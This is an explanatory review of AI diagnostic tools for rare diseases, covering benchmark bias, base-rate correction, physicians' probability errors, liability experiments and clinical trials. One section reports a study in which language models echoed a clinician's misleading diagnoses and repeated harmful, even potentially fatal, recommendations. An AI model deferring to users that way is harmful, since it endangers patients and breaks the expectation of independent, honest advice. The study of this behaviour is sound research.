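Doctors usually write up a patient for a journal because something about the case was unusual. Rare diseases therefore make up a far larger share of the published cases used to train or test a model than of the patients a doctor sees. In many test sets, every patient has a rare disease, so suggesting a rare disease is always a sensible guess. The score can't show how often the model would suggest one for a patient with a common disease.

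The usual accuracy measures add to the problem because they ignore the false positives that would follow if a physician tested for every disease on the list. Top-5 or top-10 accuracy is the share of cases in which the correct disease appears among the first five or ten suggestions. If the patient has one disease, a list of ten that includes it also contains nine wrong answers, yet it scores the same as a list with only the correct disease.

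*Rare Disease Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models at Scale* (Schumacher, Naik and Kannan, 2025) describes RareScale, a system designed to add rare diseases to a list of possible diagnoses without crowding out common ones. A rule-based program simulates cases of 575 rare diseases, and a language model turns each case into a conversation between patient and doctor. A small model learns from these conversations to suggest up to five rare diseases. GPT-4o then writes its own list of five and uses both lists to produce a final one, which may leave out all the rare diseases.

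On one set of simulated conversations, giving GPT-4o rare-disease candidates from a specialized model raised its top-5 accuracy from 56.8% to 74.4%, and the share of cases in which it ranked the correct disease first from about 29% to 33%. When GPT-4o had to supply the rare candidates itself, top-5 accuracy fell to 52.7%, so the gain came from the specialized model, not the extra prompting.

Schumacher and colleagues expect that the small model would suggest too many rare diseases if used alone. If 10 of every 1,000 patients in a clinic had one of the 575 diseases, and the model suggested five diseases for each patient, at most 10 of its 5,000 suggestions would be correct. GPT-4o's final selection should remove many of the wrong ones. But every patient in the test had a rare disease, so the test could not measure how well GPT-4o removes wrong suggestions for patients without one.

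In *MIMIC-RD*, Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five open models on real hospital records. They used a language model to help search the notes of 1,000 patients. It flagged 223, and medical students confirmed a rare disease in 145 of these. Each of the five models received each patient's findings, about 128 on average, and had to name the ten most likely rare diseases. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, ranked 20.3% of the confirmed diseases first and 40.1% in its top ten.

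These scores are low, especially since the findings came from discharge summaries, which doctors write at the end of a hospital stay. The instruction to name only rare diseases also gave the models a hint that a physician wouldn't have. A test that included the other 855 patients and allowed common diagnoses could have counted false suggestions as well as missed diseases.

Specialized software can still outperform general models on rare genetic diseases. Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy*, compared seven language models with Exomiser, a program that matches a patient's findings to catalogs of genetic and rare diseases. The test used 5,213 published cases of 378 genetic diseases:

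| Correct disease ranked | Exomiser | Best language model (o1-preview) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 35.5% | 23.6% |
| In the top three | 46.3% | 31.2% |
| In the top ten | 58.5% | 36.8% |

Several of the researchers belong to the group that develops Exomiser, and the cases were presented as lists of standardized medical terms, the format Exomiser uses. The language models, which also included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, date from early 2025 or before. The comparison is good evidence that a catalog of diseases and findings helps when a patient has a genetic disease. It doesn't address whether the patient has one, which is the harder problem in general practice.

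Scores on rare diseases depend heavily on the choice of cases. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2026) pooled 15 studies in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* and found that systems ranked the correct disease first in 43.3% of cases on average. The figure was 52.0% on the RareBench collection and 21.7% on the Phenopacket Store, the source of the cases in the Exomiser comparison. More than half of the diseases in the Phenopacket Store affect fewer than one person in a million, compared with 29% in RareBench.

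Rarity can't fully explain the scores, because models scored only 16% to 20% on a third collection that had about as many of these extremely rare diseases as RareBench. That collection had a single case of each disease, while parts of RareBench had many cases per disease. Whether a model has seen a disease in training also matters. One model trained for this task ranked the correct disease first in 47.6% of cases when the disease had appeared in its training, and in 7.0% when it hadn't. Nguyen and colleagues judged every result to be at high risk of bias, usually because the models might have seen the test cases during training.

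### Grading the whole list

Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, penalized wrong entries. They tested 21 models on 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The models ranged from older ones, such as GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Flash, to GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4. For each case, the models had to give a differential diagnosis, then tests, a final diagnosis and treatment.

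The models did worst on the differential diagnosis, where the failure rate often exceeded 80%, and best on the final diagnosis, where HealthDay (2026) reports failure rates below 40%. But an answer failed unless it included every correct option and no incorrect ones. A model that judged each option correctly 85% of the time would fail about 80% of questions with ten options. The tested models' average accuracy across all question types, which seems to have allowed partial credit, was 81% to 90%.

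A list fails whether it leaves out a dangerous disease or adds a harmless extra entry, so a failure rate of 80% doesn't mean that 80% of the lists were useless. Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle on a single answer too early, while clinicians keep several possibilities open. That may be true, but the failure rate alone can't establish it, because it also counts lists that are too long.

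The researchers also left the models' optional reasoning settings off and did not test clinicians for comparison. The cases are publicly available, so the models may have seen some of them in training, which would make the scores too high.

### When the clinician suggests a diagnosis first

A physician who consults a program often has a disease in mind already, and mentioning it can change the program's answer. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, using 61 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and eight models, some with several reasoning settings, for 21 versions in all. Each version first worked on a case alone, then received the same case with a clinician's list of diagnoses and recommended next steps, and an instruction to do its own analysis.

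After seeing an expert's list, the models shared at least three diagnoses with it in 93.5% of runs, up from 65.8% when they worked alone. The share of runs with at least three of the expert's next steps rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. The models also included the correct diagnosis in 20.4 percentage points more runs on average. Some of this gain probably came from copying, since the expert's list always contained the correct diagnosis.

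When a clinician gave models a misleading list that omitted the correct disease, the models included that disease less often, by 5.4 points on average. The drop ranged from almost none for Gemini 3 Pro to 29.8 points for GPT-4o. Models also repeated the clinician's harmful recommendations. GPT-5 on its high reasoning setting repeated 25.9% of the recommendations that expert reviewers had rated potentially fatal, the most dangerous category.

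If the woman's physician writes that she might have a pheochromocytoma and the program then puts it on the list, the agreement is weak evidence that she has it. A physician who treats the program's answer as an independent second opinion counts the same suspicion twice. The physician can avoid this by asking for the program's list before mentioning the tumor. Lopez and colleagues also found that, in the three models they tried, stating the clinician's uncertainty in the prompt recovered the accuracy lost to misleading input and kept the benefit of expert input.

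### Correcting for a different base rate

If a model's estimates are accurate for one group of patients, a simple calculation can adapt them to another. As long as the likelihood ratio of the findings stays the same, only the starting odds in Bayes' rule need to change:

*new odds = old odds × (prior odds in the new group / prior odds in the old group)*

Here "prior odds" means the base rate expressed as odds. Suppose 10% of the patients in a model's training cases had the disease, and the model estimates a 50% probability for a new patient. The prior odds in training were 1 to 9, and the findings raised them to 1 to 1, so the likelihood ratio was 9. In a clinic where 0.1% of patients have the disease, the prior odds are 1 to 999. Multiplying by 9 gives 9 to 999, a probability of about 0.9%.

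The table shows what other estimates from the same model would become:

| Estimate from the case set (base rate 10%) | In a clinic with a base rate of 1% | In a clinic with a base rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 8% | 0.9% |
| 90% | 45% | 7.5% |
| 99% | 90% | 47% |

The correction can change whether a test is justified. The original estimate of 50% is above both thresholds in the earlier example, 0.4% and 3.8%, but the corrected estimate of 0.9% is above only the lower one.

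The correction can also reorder a list. Suppose the model gives pheochromocytoma 50%, panic disorder 30% and an overactive thyroid 20%, and each made up 10% of the case set. In the clinic, their base rates are 0.1%, 5% and 1%. Multiplying each estimate by the disease's base rate in the clinic, dividing by its 10% share of the case set and rescaling the results to total 100% gives about 86% for panic disorder, 11% for an overactive thyroid and 3% for pheochromocytoma, which drops from first place to last. The tumor's probability is higher than the 0.9% in the simpler calculation because the two diseases that resemble it are also less common in the clinic than in the case set.

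The simpler formula therefore assumes that the findings are equally common in the clinic and the case set among people with the disease, and also among people without it. This assumption can easily fail for published cases, which may describe more severe or more typical illness than a family doctor sees early on. The original estimate must also be well calibrated for the case set, because any error in it carries over to the estimate for the clinic.

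For a general chatbot, the biggest difficulty is finding the old base rate. The chatbot's training text is not a group of patients, so there may be no meaningful figure to put into the formula. If the prompt says the patient is in primary care, the model may also have adjusted its answer already, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet seems to have done in the quiz experiment. Applying the full correction as well would make the probability too low, and a patient who needed the test might not get it.

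## How clinicians and patients interpret a low probability

A program might correctly give the woman with the spells a 1% chance of having a pheochromocytoma, and her doctor might still act as if the chance were 10%. Doctors have their own estimates of how likely a disease is, and surveys in the United States and Turkey found that these are usually much too high.

### Doctors' estimates before and after a test

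*Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (Morgan, Pineles and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 553 American primary care practitioners, about half of them doctors in training. The survey described four patients: a 45-year-old woman at an annual visit with no symptoms of breast cancer and no particular risk factors; a 43-year-old woman with atypical chest pain but a normal heart tracing; a 35-year-old smoker with a fever, a cough and reduced breath sounds; and a 65-year-old man with foul-smelling urine but no pain or difficulty urinating.

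The practitioners estimated the probability of a disease in each patient before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. The table gives their median estimates, with the range supported by published evidence in parentheses:

| Disease and test | Before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, chest X-ray | 80% (25–42%) | 95% (46–65%) | 50% (10–19%) |
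| Breast cancer, mammogram | 5% (0.2–0.3%) | 50% (3–9%) | 5% (under 0.05%) |
| Reduced blood flow to the heart, stress test | 10% (1–4.4%) | 70% (2–11%) | 5% (0.4–2.5%) |
| Urinary tract infection, urine culture | 20% (0–1%) | 80% (0–8.3%) | 5% (0–0.1%) |

Morgan and colleagues conclude that practitioners overestimated the probability of disease by 2 to 10 times, but some errors were larger. For example, the median estimate for breast cancer before the mammogram was about 20 times too high. An error that large can easily change a decision. The testing thresholds in the earlier example were 0.4% and 3.8%, so a clinician who estimates 5% when the true probability is 0.3% would place the patient above both thresholds instead of below them.

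Most of the error came from the pretest estimates. A practitioner who starts at 5% and interprets a positive mammogram correctly arrives at 41–63%, so the typical answer of 50% was reasonable given the inaccurate starting estimate. With the stress test, however, practitioners overestimated the effect of a positive result. It only doubles or nearly triples the odds of heart disease, but they multiplied the odds by about 21. Starting from 10%, they should have ended near 20%, but they answered 70%.

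Software that supplies an accurate pretest probability could correct the first kind of error but not the second. Another survey question stated the base rate. It described a disease that affects 1 in 1,000 people and a test with 100% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and asked how likely someone with a positive result was to have the disease. The right answer is 2%, because about 50 people without the disease test positive for every one who has it. The median answer was 95%, the same as the test's specificity.

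These were short written cases, and many of the respondents worked in teaching hospitals, where patients tend to be sicker. One respondent objected that estimating a probability "isn't how you do medicine", so the percentages may be a poor guide to what these practitioners do. But many said they would act on their estimates. After a positive stress test, 78% said they would treat the woman with chest pain for heart disease, although her probability of having it was at most 11%.

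Ataç, Küçükali and colleagues adapted the survey for 414 family physicians in Istanbul (*Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, 2024) and got the same 95% on the 1-in-1,000 question. Before any screening test, the physicians gave a patient without symptoms a 10% chance of breast cancer and a 5% chance of cervical cancer, compared with evidence-based figures of 0.2–0.3% and 0.01%. Breast cancer is therefore at least 20 times as likely as cervical cancer in such a patient, but the physicians' estimates differed only by a factor of two, as if they used 5 or 10% to mean "unlikely". Physicians who think this way may see little difference between 0.1% and 1% on a program's list, even though a testing threshold can lie between them. The surveyed physicians did much better with COVID-19, which was common at the time, estimating an 80% chance before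 the test when the evidence supported 45–56%.

Base-rate neglect also depends on the case. In *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies*, Parisien, Drost and colleagues (2026) gave surgeons eight scenarios with four possible answers each. In one, a patient had a 5% chance of a broken scaphoid, a small bone in the wrist, and then a positive CT scan raised the chance to about 15%. Only 11% of the surgeons chose the answer that reflected this, while 35% relied entirely or mainly on the scan. The other 54% agreed that a positive scan makes a fracture more likely but not certain. That answer is true, but it doesn't show how likely they thought a fracture was.

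Half of the surgeons gave the best answer when a scenario compared two patients with identical knee scans but very different histories. In another scenario, the probability of disease was 99% before a good test came back negative. It should have fallen only to about 84%, but 23% of the surgeons thought the disease was now unlikely. So base-rate neglect can also lead doctors to dismiss a disease that the patient probably has. Most of the surgeons were experienced academics who had volunteered for research, and Parisien and colleagues expect others to do worse.

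Some doctors underestimate the probability of an unlikely disease. In *Base-Rate Error in the Interpretation of Immunohistochemistry*, Galloway (2011) asked senior British pathologists about a patient with a 99% chance of tumor A and a 1% chance of tumor B, who then had a positive stain that is eight times as common in tumor B. The correct probability of tumor B after the stain is 7.5%. The pathologists' answers ranged from 0 to 100%. Their median was 10%, close to correct, but 38% of them gave at least double the right figure and 33% gave half of it or less. Only 43 of the 82 who took the survey answered the question.

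These pathologists came much closer to the correct answer than the practitioners who answered 95%. This may be because Galloway's question named the far more likely alternative, tumor A, while the 1-in-1,000 question mentioned only the disease being tested for.

### How naming a disease can make it seem more likely

In 1994, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory to explain such effects. According to the theory, people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so their estimate for the same event changes with the description. For example, "death due to an accident" usually seems less probable than a list of traffic accidents, drowning, electrocution and "any other accident", although the two mean the same thing. A detailed description reminds people of possibilities they had forgotten and draws attention to those they already had in mind.

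In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) tested whether naming more diagnoses changes the probabilities that doctors and medical students assign. They described a young woman with pain in the lower right abdomen to 59 hospital doctors. Half divided 100% among gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a longer list that also named appendicitis and two other diseases. Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" 50% on average. Doctors with the long list gave an average total of 69% to the three added diseases and "none of the above", and they gave gastroenteritis 16%, compared with 31% on the short list.

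In a second experiment, 52 physicians read about a man who had had a heart attack. Each estimated the probability of one of four outcomes, from dying in the hospital to living more than ten years. Exactly one of the four had to happen, but the average estimates added up to 164%. When medical students considered only two outcomes, survival and death in the hospital, the estimates added up to 99%. The physicians had apparently given too little weight to the outcomes they weren't asked about.

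Naming serious diagnoses can also lead clinicians to recommend more tests. Redelmeier and colleagues described a woman with lupus, a fever and a headache to 148 medical students. Some read that many diagnoses were possible, "including sinusitis". Others read the same case with four more serious conditions also named, such as bleeding around the brain. In the first group, 20% recommended a CT scan of the head, compared with 32% in the second.

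Support theory suggests that the rest of a diagnosis generator's list matters as much as the rare disease. If the woman's physician sees "pheochromocytoma" next to "other causes", the tumor will probably seem more likely than it is. Splitting "other causes" into migraine, panic attacks and ordinary high blood pressure should make the tumor seem less likely, much as the longer list did for gastroenteritis. Adding ten more rare diseases could instead increase testing, by making rare diseases as a group seem more likely.

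A physician could reasonably treat the mention of a disease as evidence for it, since someone presumably had a reason to mention it. Redelmeier and colleagues answer that this can't explain all their results, because the students' two estimates added up to almost exactly 100%. Treating a mention as evidence is more reasonable with diagnostic software, which is supposed to name diseases that fit the findings. But if the software's stated probability of 1% already accounts for those findings, a physician who raises the estimate because the disease is on the list counts the findings twice.

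Researchers wrote the lists in these experiments, so the results can't show how strongly physicians react when an AI names the diseases. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026) describes a related experiment in which an AI had wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Physicians gave those patients more doses and judged the drug more effective in them, whether or not they considered the AI reliable. That experiment tested the effect of a wrong label rather than support theory. A direct test would give physicians the same case and the same AI estimate for the tumor, and vary only how many of the other possible diagnoses the AI names.

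### Words, percentages and natural frequencies

Software can avoid numbers by calling a diagnosis "unlikely" or saying that it "cannot be excluded", but readers will still form some idea of the probability. Andreadis, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, reviewed 33 studies of how people without medical training interpret such phrases:

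| Phrase | Average interpretation | Lowest and highest study averages |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | 10% | 7–21% |
| Unlikely | 18% | 13–27% |
| Possible | 43% | 37–62% |
| Common | 59% | 34–71% |

Individuals varied far more, with some putting "unlikely" at 0% and others at 85%. European guidelines for drug labels reserve "rare" for side effects with a probability of 0.01–0.1%, so the average reader's estimate of 10% is at least 100 times too high. If the woman with the spells reads that a pheochromocytoma is "unlikely" and takes this to mean 18%, she will think her risk is far above the 3.8% threshold and may well insist on the test.

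Clinicians also disagree about such phrases. In *Communication in radiology*, radiologists and the physicians who read their reports gave "suggestive of" almost the same average certainty score, 7.8 and 7.6, but individual ratings of the phrases varied widely. Most of both groups wanted a standard vocabulary.

But the usual standards are too coarse for rare diseases. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* gives 30% or less as the conventional meaning of "unlikely", a range that contains every testing threshold discussed so far. More extreme phrases don't solve the problem. In *Verbal probabilities*, readers took "almost no chance" to mean a higher probability than the official guideline for intelligence analysts specifies. "Cannot be excluded" is worse, because it is true of any disease with a probability above zero.

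Most patients prefer to be given probabilities as numbers, either alone or with words. A majority did in 10 of the 12 groups compared in a review by Andreadis and colleagues. Doctors often don't provide numbers. One survey in the review found that family physicians describing the risk of heart disease used numbers or charts in only 27% of visits.

A percentage removes the ambiguity of a phrase, but it doesn't help people much to combine a base rate with a test result. Natural frequencies, which are counts of people from a single group, make this easier. Galloway uses them to restate the tumor problem. Of 1,000 patients with similar slides, 10 have tumor B, and 8 of those stain positive. The other 990 have tumor A, and 99 of them also stain positive. So 8 of the 107 patients with a positive stain have tumor B, or 7.5%. Galloway didn't try this version on the pathologists, but he cites work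 by the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who found that natural frequencies improved the estimates of professionals and the public.

Graphics may also help. Ataç and colleagues cite a study in which 8% of doctors' estimates were correct when the doctors had a test's sensitivity and specificity, 34% when they had likelihood ratios and 73% when they had a graphic.

Natural frequencies are more useful for showing what would follow from a test, such as the 9 true and 50 false positives in the earlier example, than for stating a single probability. "10 in 1,000" and "1%" contain the same information, and neither requires any calculation. Software could calculate the expected test results itself, provided it has a sound base rate.

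### Whether hedged radiology reports lead to more scans

Radiologists have dealt with this problem for much longer than AI developers. In radiology, "hedging" means using evasive wording to avoid commitment, which McCoubrie (2026), in *The rules of actionable reporting*, distinguishes from clearly expressing honest doubt. *Improved Diagnostic Confidence Imparted by Radiologists in Radiology Reports After Educational Interventions* (2024) lists fear of lawsuits as one motive for hedging, though McCoubrie cites evidence that it doesn't protect radiologists from liability.

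Some of the vagueness in CT reports is avoidable. In *Indeterminate CT reporting of adult acute appendicitis* (2026), researchers reclassified reports by comparing their wording with set levels of certainty, without looking at the scans again. The share of indeterminate reports fell from 15.5% to 12.0%. Clearer wording might spare some patients a referral to a surgeon, but the researchers only reclassified reports and did not change anyone's care.

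People often say that hedging leads to unnecessary procedures. *Data-Efficient Language Model for Assessing Pulmonary Embolism Diagnostic Certainty From Radiology Reports* (2026) states this as background but doesn't measure it. McCoubrie quotes a radiologist's plausible opinion that insecure clinicians feel legal pressure to follow any suggestion of more imaging.

According to McCoubrie, clinicians ignore 20–50% of radiologists' recommendations and are more likely to follow firm ones than conditional ones. A softly worded suggestion may therefore lead to fewer scans than a firm one. However, radiologists who hedge may also make more suggestions. RSNA's *Radiologists Vary in Follow-Up Imaging Recommendations* reports that whether the same finding leads to a recommendation can depend on who reads the scan.

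There is little evidence from radiology that hedging in a report causes more testing by itself. Radiologists hedge more when the images are unclear, and unclear images are a good reason for another scan, so comparing the number of scans after hedged and unhedged reports can't isolate the effect of the wording. Researchers still need to vary the wording of otherwise identical reports and see what clinicians order.

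### Why a doctor who understands the number may still order the test

A physician may know that 1% means 1 in 100 and still order a test that is expected to do more harm than good. One reason is anticipated regret, the expectation of feeling terrible if an untested patient turns out to have the disease. A missed tumor can later be traced to a particular patient, a date and the doctor who could have found it, while the harm from false positives is spread over many patients and often dealt with by other doctors.

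Regret can lower the threshold enough to change whether a patient is tested. In the earlier example with the weaker treatment, a patient with a 1% chance of disease was below the 3.8% threshold. Suppose a missed case would lose the patient 100 days of healthy life, but the doctor treats it as five times as bad because of the guilt and blame that would follow. Counting the loss as 500 days lowers the threshold to about 0.8%, so the patient has the test even though the doctor has judged the probability correctly. Regret can also discourage action when doctors fear causing harm, as it may have done in the tuberculosis studies, but a blood test rarely raises that fear.

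Patients' expectations also encourage testing. Most people in the British survey wanted a cancer test even at a stated risk of 1%. Explaining that risk accurately may not reduce the demand, and refusing the test takes longer than ordering it. A patient who has already seen the disease on a chatbot's list may also think that a clinician who refuses the test is not taking the symptoms seriously.

### Liability for ignoring an AI

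A lawyer can later use the record that a software suggestion creates. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors. In one case, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. About 56% of the jurors sided with the patient when no AI was mentioned, 50% when an AI had also missed the bleeding, and nearly 75% when the AI had found it.

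When both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleeding, half of the jurors who weren't told the AI's false omission rate (the share of its negative results that are wrong) sided with the patient, compared with a third of those who were told. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, reports that people who know an AI makes mistakes also have more sympathy for radiologists who contradict it.

How a radiologist uses AI also affects how mock jurors judge a missed finding. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up in which 282 mock jurors considered a case where an AI flagged a brain scan and the radiologist wrongly found nothing. Nearly 75% said the radiologist had failed in the duty of care after reading the scan once, with the flag already visible, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and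 after seeing the flag. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, warns that fear of disagreeing with AI leads to follow-up tests that are uncomfortable and costly for patients.

By the same logic, the woman's physician might be safer writing down a differential diagnosis before opening the program's list. But these experiments used yes-or-no flags, and the AI was right whenever it disagreed with the radiologist. Jurors might be more forgiving of a doctor who didn't test for a disease if the software had put its probability at 1%, because they could see from that number how often such a suggestion is wrong. Similar information helped the radiologists. The doctor wouldn't have this defense if the list named the tumor without a probability.

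Jurors may also care whether the AI's advice agrees with normal practice. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, asked 2,808 people to judge a doctor whose cancer patient had come to harm. The participants were American and German members of the public and German physicians, whose profession provides expert witnesses for German courts. All three groups thought it was less reasonable to reject the AI's advice than to accept it when the advice matched standard care, but about equally reasonable when it didn't.

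The case concerned a chemotherapy dose, so it is only indirect evidence about diagnosis. If the same attitude applies to tests, a doctor who follows a guideline against testing low-risk patients has little to fear from rejecting an AI's suggestion to test. But most rare diseases may have no guideline on when not to test.

Radiologists sometimes overrule AI, but less often as they get used to it. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists who read more than 100,000 scans during the introduction of a program that detects blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of its positive findings at first, but only 12% by the second year. The rejection rate alone doesn't show whether they had learned when the program was right or had become less willing to disagree with it.

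## Whether diagnostic suggestions lead to more tests

A physician who sees pheochromocytoma on a program's list can ignore it, ask more questions or order the blood test. In the experiment described earlier, medical students recommended more CT scans when more serious conditions were named, but the experiment involved no real patients or software. Studies of diagnostic software have had mixed results. Testing changed little in two studies of a program that only names diseases. In a study of a language model that also recommends tests, planned testing rose for two conditions and fell for a third.

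More testing isn't always overtesting, so researchers need to count both the tests that software adds and the cases those tests find.

### A simulation with a list of diseases

In *Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system* (2006), Ramnarayan, Roberts and colleagues tested an early version of Isabel, a diagnosis generator for childhood diseases. A doctor types in a child's findings, and Isabel lists ten diseases to consider. It doesn't rank them by probability or recommend tests.

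The 76 participants were British pediatricians and final-year medical students. Each worked through up to 12 written cases based on real children in emergency departments, for 751 attempts in total. For each case, they wrote down their diagnoses, tests and treatments, looked at Isabel's list and then revised their plans. They couldn't reread the case before revising, so the changes probably came from the list rather than a second look at the case. Two senior pediatricians judged which diagnoses and tests were important.

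In one attempt out of eight, participants added an important diagnosis after seeing the list. Among the 52 people who finished all their cases, the average number of diagnoses per case rose from 3.9 to 5.7, and irrelevant ones doubled from 0.7 to 1.4. Students added 1.1 irrelevant diagnoses per case, while consultants, the most senior doctors, added 0.3. But irrelevant or harmful tests rose by only 0.09 per case, or about one extra test in every 11 cases, so participants evidently listed many diseases without planning to test for them.

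The benefit to testing was also small. Participants added 86 important tests but dropped 64 others that they had planned before seeing the list. The net gain was 22, or about 0.03 per case, a third of the increase in irrelevant or harmful tests. The true ratio may be better, because Ramnarayan and colleagues report that participants added an "inappropriate" test in only 7 of the 751 attempts, presumably using a stricter definition. The participants' overall score for the quality of test plans rose slightly, from 0.345 to 0.364 out of 1.

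Isabel's developers ran this study. Ramnarayan later became an adviser to the company that sells the program, another researcher became its clinical director, and three of the researchers held stock options in it. They recruited the pediatricians from Isabel's registered users, although few used it regularly. The pediatricians may have ordered more tests in the simulation than they would in practice, because an extra test has no consequences in a written case, or fewer, because no worried parent was asking for one.

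### A randomized trial in Swiss emergency departments

Hautz, Marcin and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnoses supported by a computerised diagnostic decision support system versus conventional diagnoses*, tested a later version, Isabel Pro, on real patients. Their trial, DDX-BRO, ran in four Swiss emergency departments that alternated between periods with and without the program. It included 1,204 adults with abdominal pain, fainting, unexplained fever or vague complaints such as weakness. Nurses urged the resident physicians to consult the program right after examining the patient, early enough for it to influence which tests they ordered.

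The main outcome was "diagnostic quality risk", which a patient had if they died, needed unscheduled care or received a different diagnosis within about two weeks, or if they moved unexpectedly to intensive care within a day of arriving. It occurred in 18% of patients in each group, with an adjusted odds ratio of 0.96 (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 1.30).

The program also made little difference to testing in the emergency department:

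| Test | With Isabel Pro | Without it | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT | 40% | 38% | 0.97 (0.75–1.26) |
| MRI | 4% | 3% | 1.05 (0.92–1.41) |
| Ultrasound | 46% | 48% | 0.97 (0.75–1.23) |
| X-ray | 12% | 13% | 0.84 (0.56–1.24) |
| Blood test | 95% | 96% | 0.69 (0.38–1.23) |
| Urine test | 62% | 66% | 0.87 (0.67–1.14) |
| Sputum test | 25% | 19% | 1.31 (0.93–1.84) |

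An odds ratio above 1 means that doctors used the test more with the program, after adjustment for differences between the groups, such as age and symptoms. This adjustment is why the ratio for CT is slightly below 1 even though the unadjusted rate was slightly higher with the program.

The confidence intervals do not rule out a modest change. If 38% of patients would have had a CT scan without the program, the interval for CT runs from about 31% to 43% with it. The median cost of the emergency visit was 884 Swiss francs with the program and 908 without it. After adjustment, the estimated difference in cost was zero, with an interval from about 7% lower to 7% higher.

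The effect may have been small partly because the doctors didn't take up many of the suggestions. At discharge, they recorded no possible diagnosis besides the main one for 79% of patients when they had the program and 78% when they didn't, whereas participants' lists in the earlier simulation grew by almost half. The trial is good evidence that making Isabel Pro available did not greatly increase testing in these departments, but weaker evidence of what happens when doctors take a suggested disease seriously. A senior doctor also discussed every case with the resident before the patient left, and may have talked some residents out of unnecessary tests.

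One outcome was worse with the program: 10% of patients in that group sought unscheduled care within seven days, compared with 7% of the others (odds ratio 1.60, 95% confidence interval 1.05 to 2.45). Hautz and colleagues don't explain this. The difference was smaller and compatible with chance at three days (5% and 4%) and at 14 days (12% and 11%). They made more than a dozen comparisons, so this one could easily be a coincidence. If it is real, it could mean more testing, because patients who come back may have more tests. The table doesn't include those tests, since it covers only the first emergency visit.

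### Language-model feedback in two Nigerian clinics

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, studied a language model that commented on the whole care plan, including which tests to add or drop. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, community health workers with a three-year diploma examined 660 patients, wrote a plan for each and revised it after reading the model's feedback.

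A physician then examined the same patient independently and provided the actual care. Afterward, the physician rated the health worker's two plans without being told which one came after the feedback. The researchers also offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infection and anemia to patients with relevant symptoms, to check whether the tests in each plan would have found anything.

The number of tests that physicians judged unlikely to be useful rose from 0.080 to 0.102 per patient after the feedback. This is an increase of more than a quarter, but it amounts to only about ten tests among the 450 patients in that comparison. The changes were larger for the individual conditions:

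| | Urinary infection | Anemia | Malaria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test planned before feedback | 7.6% | 9.1% | 54.4% |
| Test planned after feedback | 11.6% | 14.5% | 50.4% |
| Test ordered by the physician | 4.0% | 4.5% | 24.0% |
| Missed cases before feedback | 3.7% | 10.0% | 0.3% |
| Missed cases after feedback | 3.4% | 9.8% | 0.5% |

A missed case here is a patient who tested positive but for whom the health worker had planned no test. None of the changes in missed cases was statistically significant. When Abaluck and colleagues used the physicians' test orders as the standard instead, they did find an improvement for anemia. The share of patients for whom the health worker left out an anemia test that the physician ordered fell from 3.6% to 2.8%.

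The model's feedback led health workers to plan 15 more urine tests and 27 more anemia tests, and each group of tests found one more case. About 11% of the patients eligible for anemia testing had an abnormal result, so 27 patients picked at random would have included about three cases. There is therefore no sign that the feedback identified patients with anemia better than random selection would, although the low count could be due to chance, since a random 27 would include one case or none about one time in five.

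The extra tests may still have been worthwhile. A urine test cost about 50 cents, and finding one case in every 15 tests is a good yield if treatment helps. Abaluck and colleagues point out that the balance could change if the calculation included patients' time and the antibiotic resistance that comes from treating infections. Including either would raise the testing threshold.

#### What the model's instructions said about tests

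The researchers had written the model's instructions specifically to limit tests. The model was to avoid "low-value care" and recommend a test only when it was critical to diagnosis or treatment. The instructions also included rules for some diseases. The model was to suggest a malaria test only if nothing else explained the fever, and an anemia test if the patient had chronic fatigue, dizziness, breathlessness on exertion or lack of energy. The instructions had no rule for when to test for a urinary infection, although the urine test was on the list of available tests.

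Testing fell for malaria, where the model had a restrictive rule, and rose for anemia, where the rule covered very common complaints. It also rose for urinary infection, where the model had only the general instruction to avoid unnecessary tests. Three conditions are too few to show that the rules caused these changes, but the pattern suggests that a general warning against overtesting may not be enough and that developers need to state when each test is justified.

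The health workers were only slightly better than chance at telling good advice from poor. The model made almost one recommendation about laboratory tests per patient, and 53% of these would have moved the plan further from the physician's, while 40% would have moved it closer. Health workers followed 45% of the test recommendations. Of those they followed, 43% moved the plan closer to the physician's, and about 37% of those they ignored would have done so. In one case, the model recommended confirming that a malaria test was positive before starting treatment. The health worker removed the test and kept the malaria drug, and that patient's test turned out to be positive.

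Some of the bad advice came from incomplete notes. When the researchers gave the model the physician's description of the symptoms instead of the health worker's, it made more test recommendations that agreed with the physician's plan (0.47 per patient, up from 0.37) and fewer that didn't (0.42, down from 0.49). Even then, nearly half of its test recommendations would have moved the plan away from the physician's.

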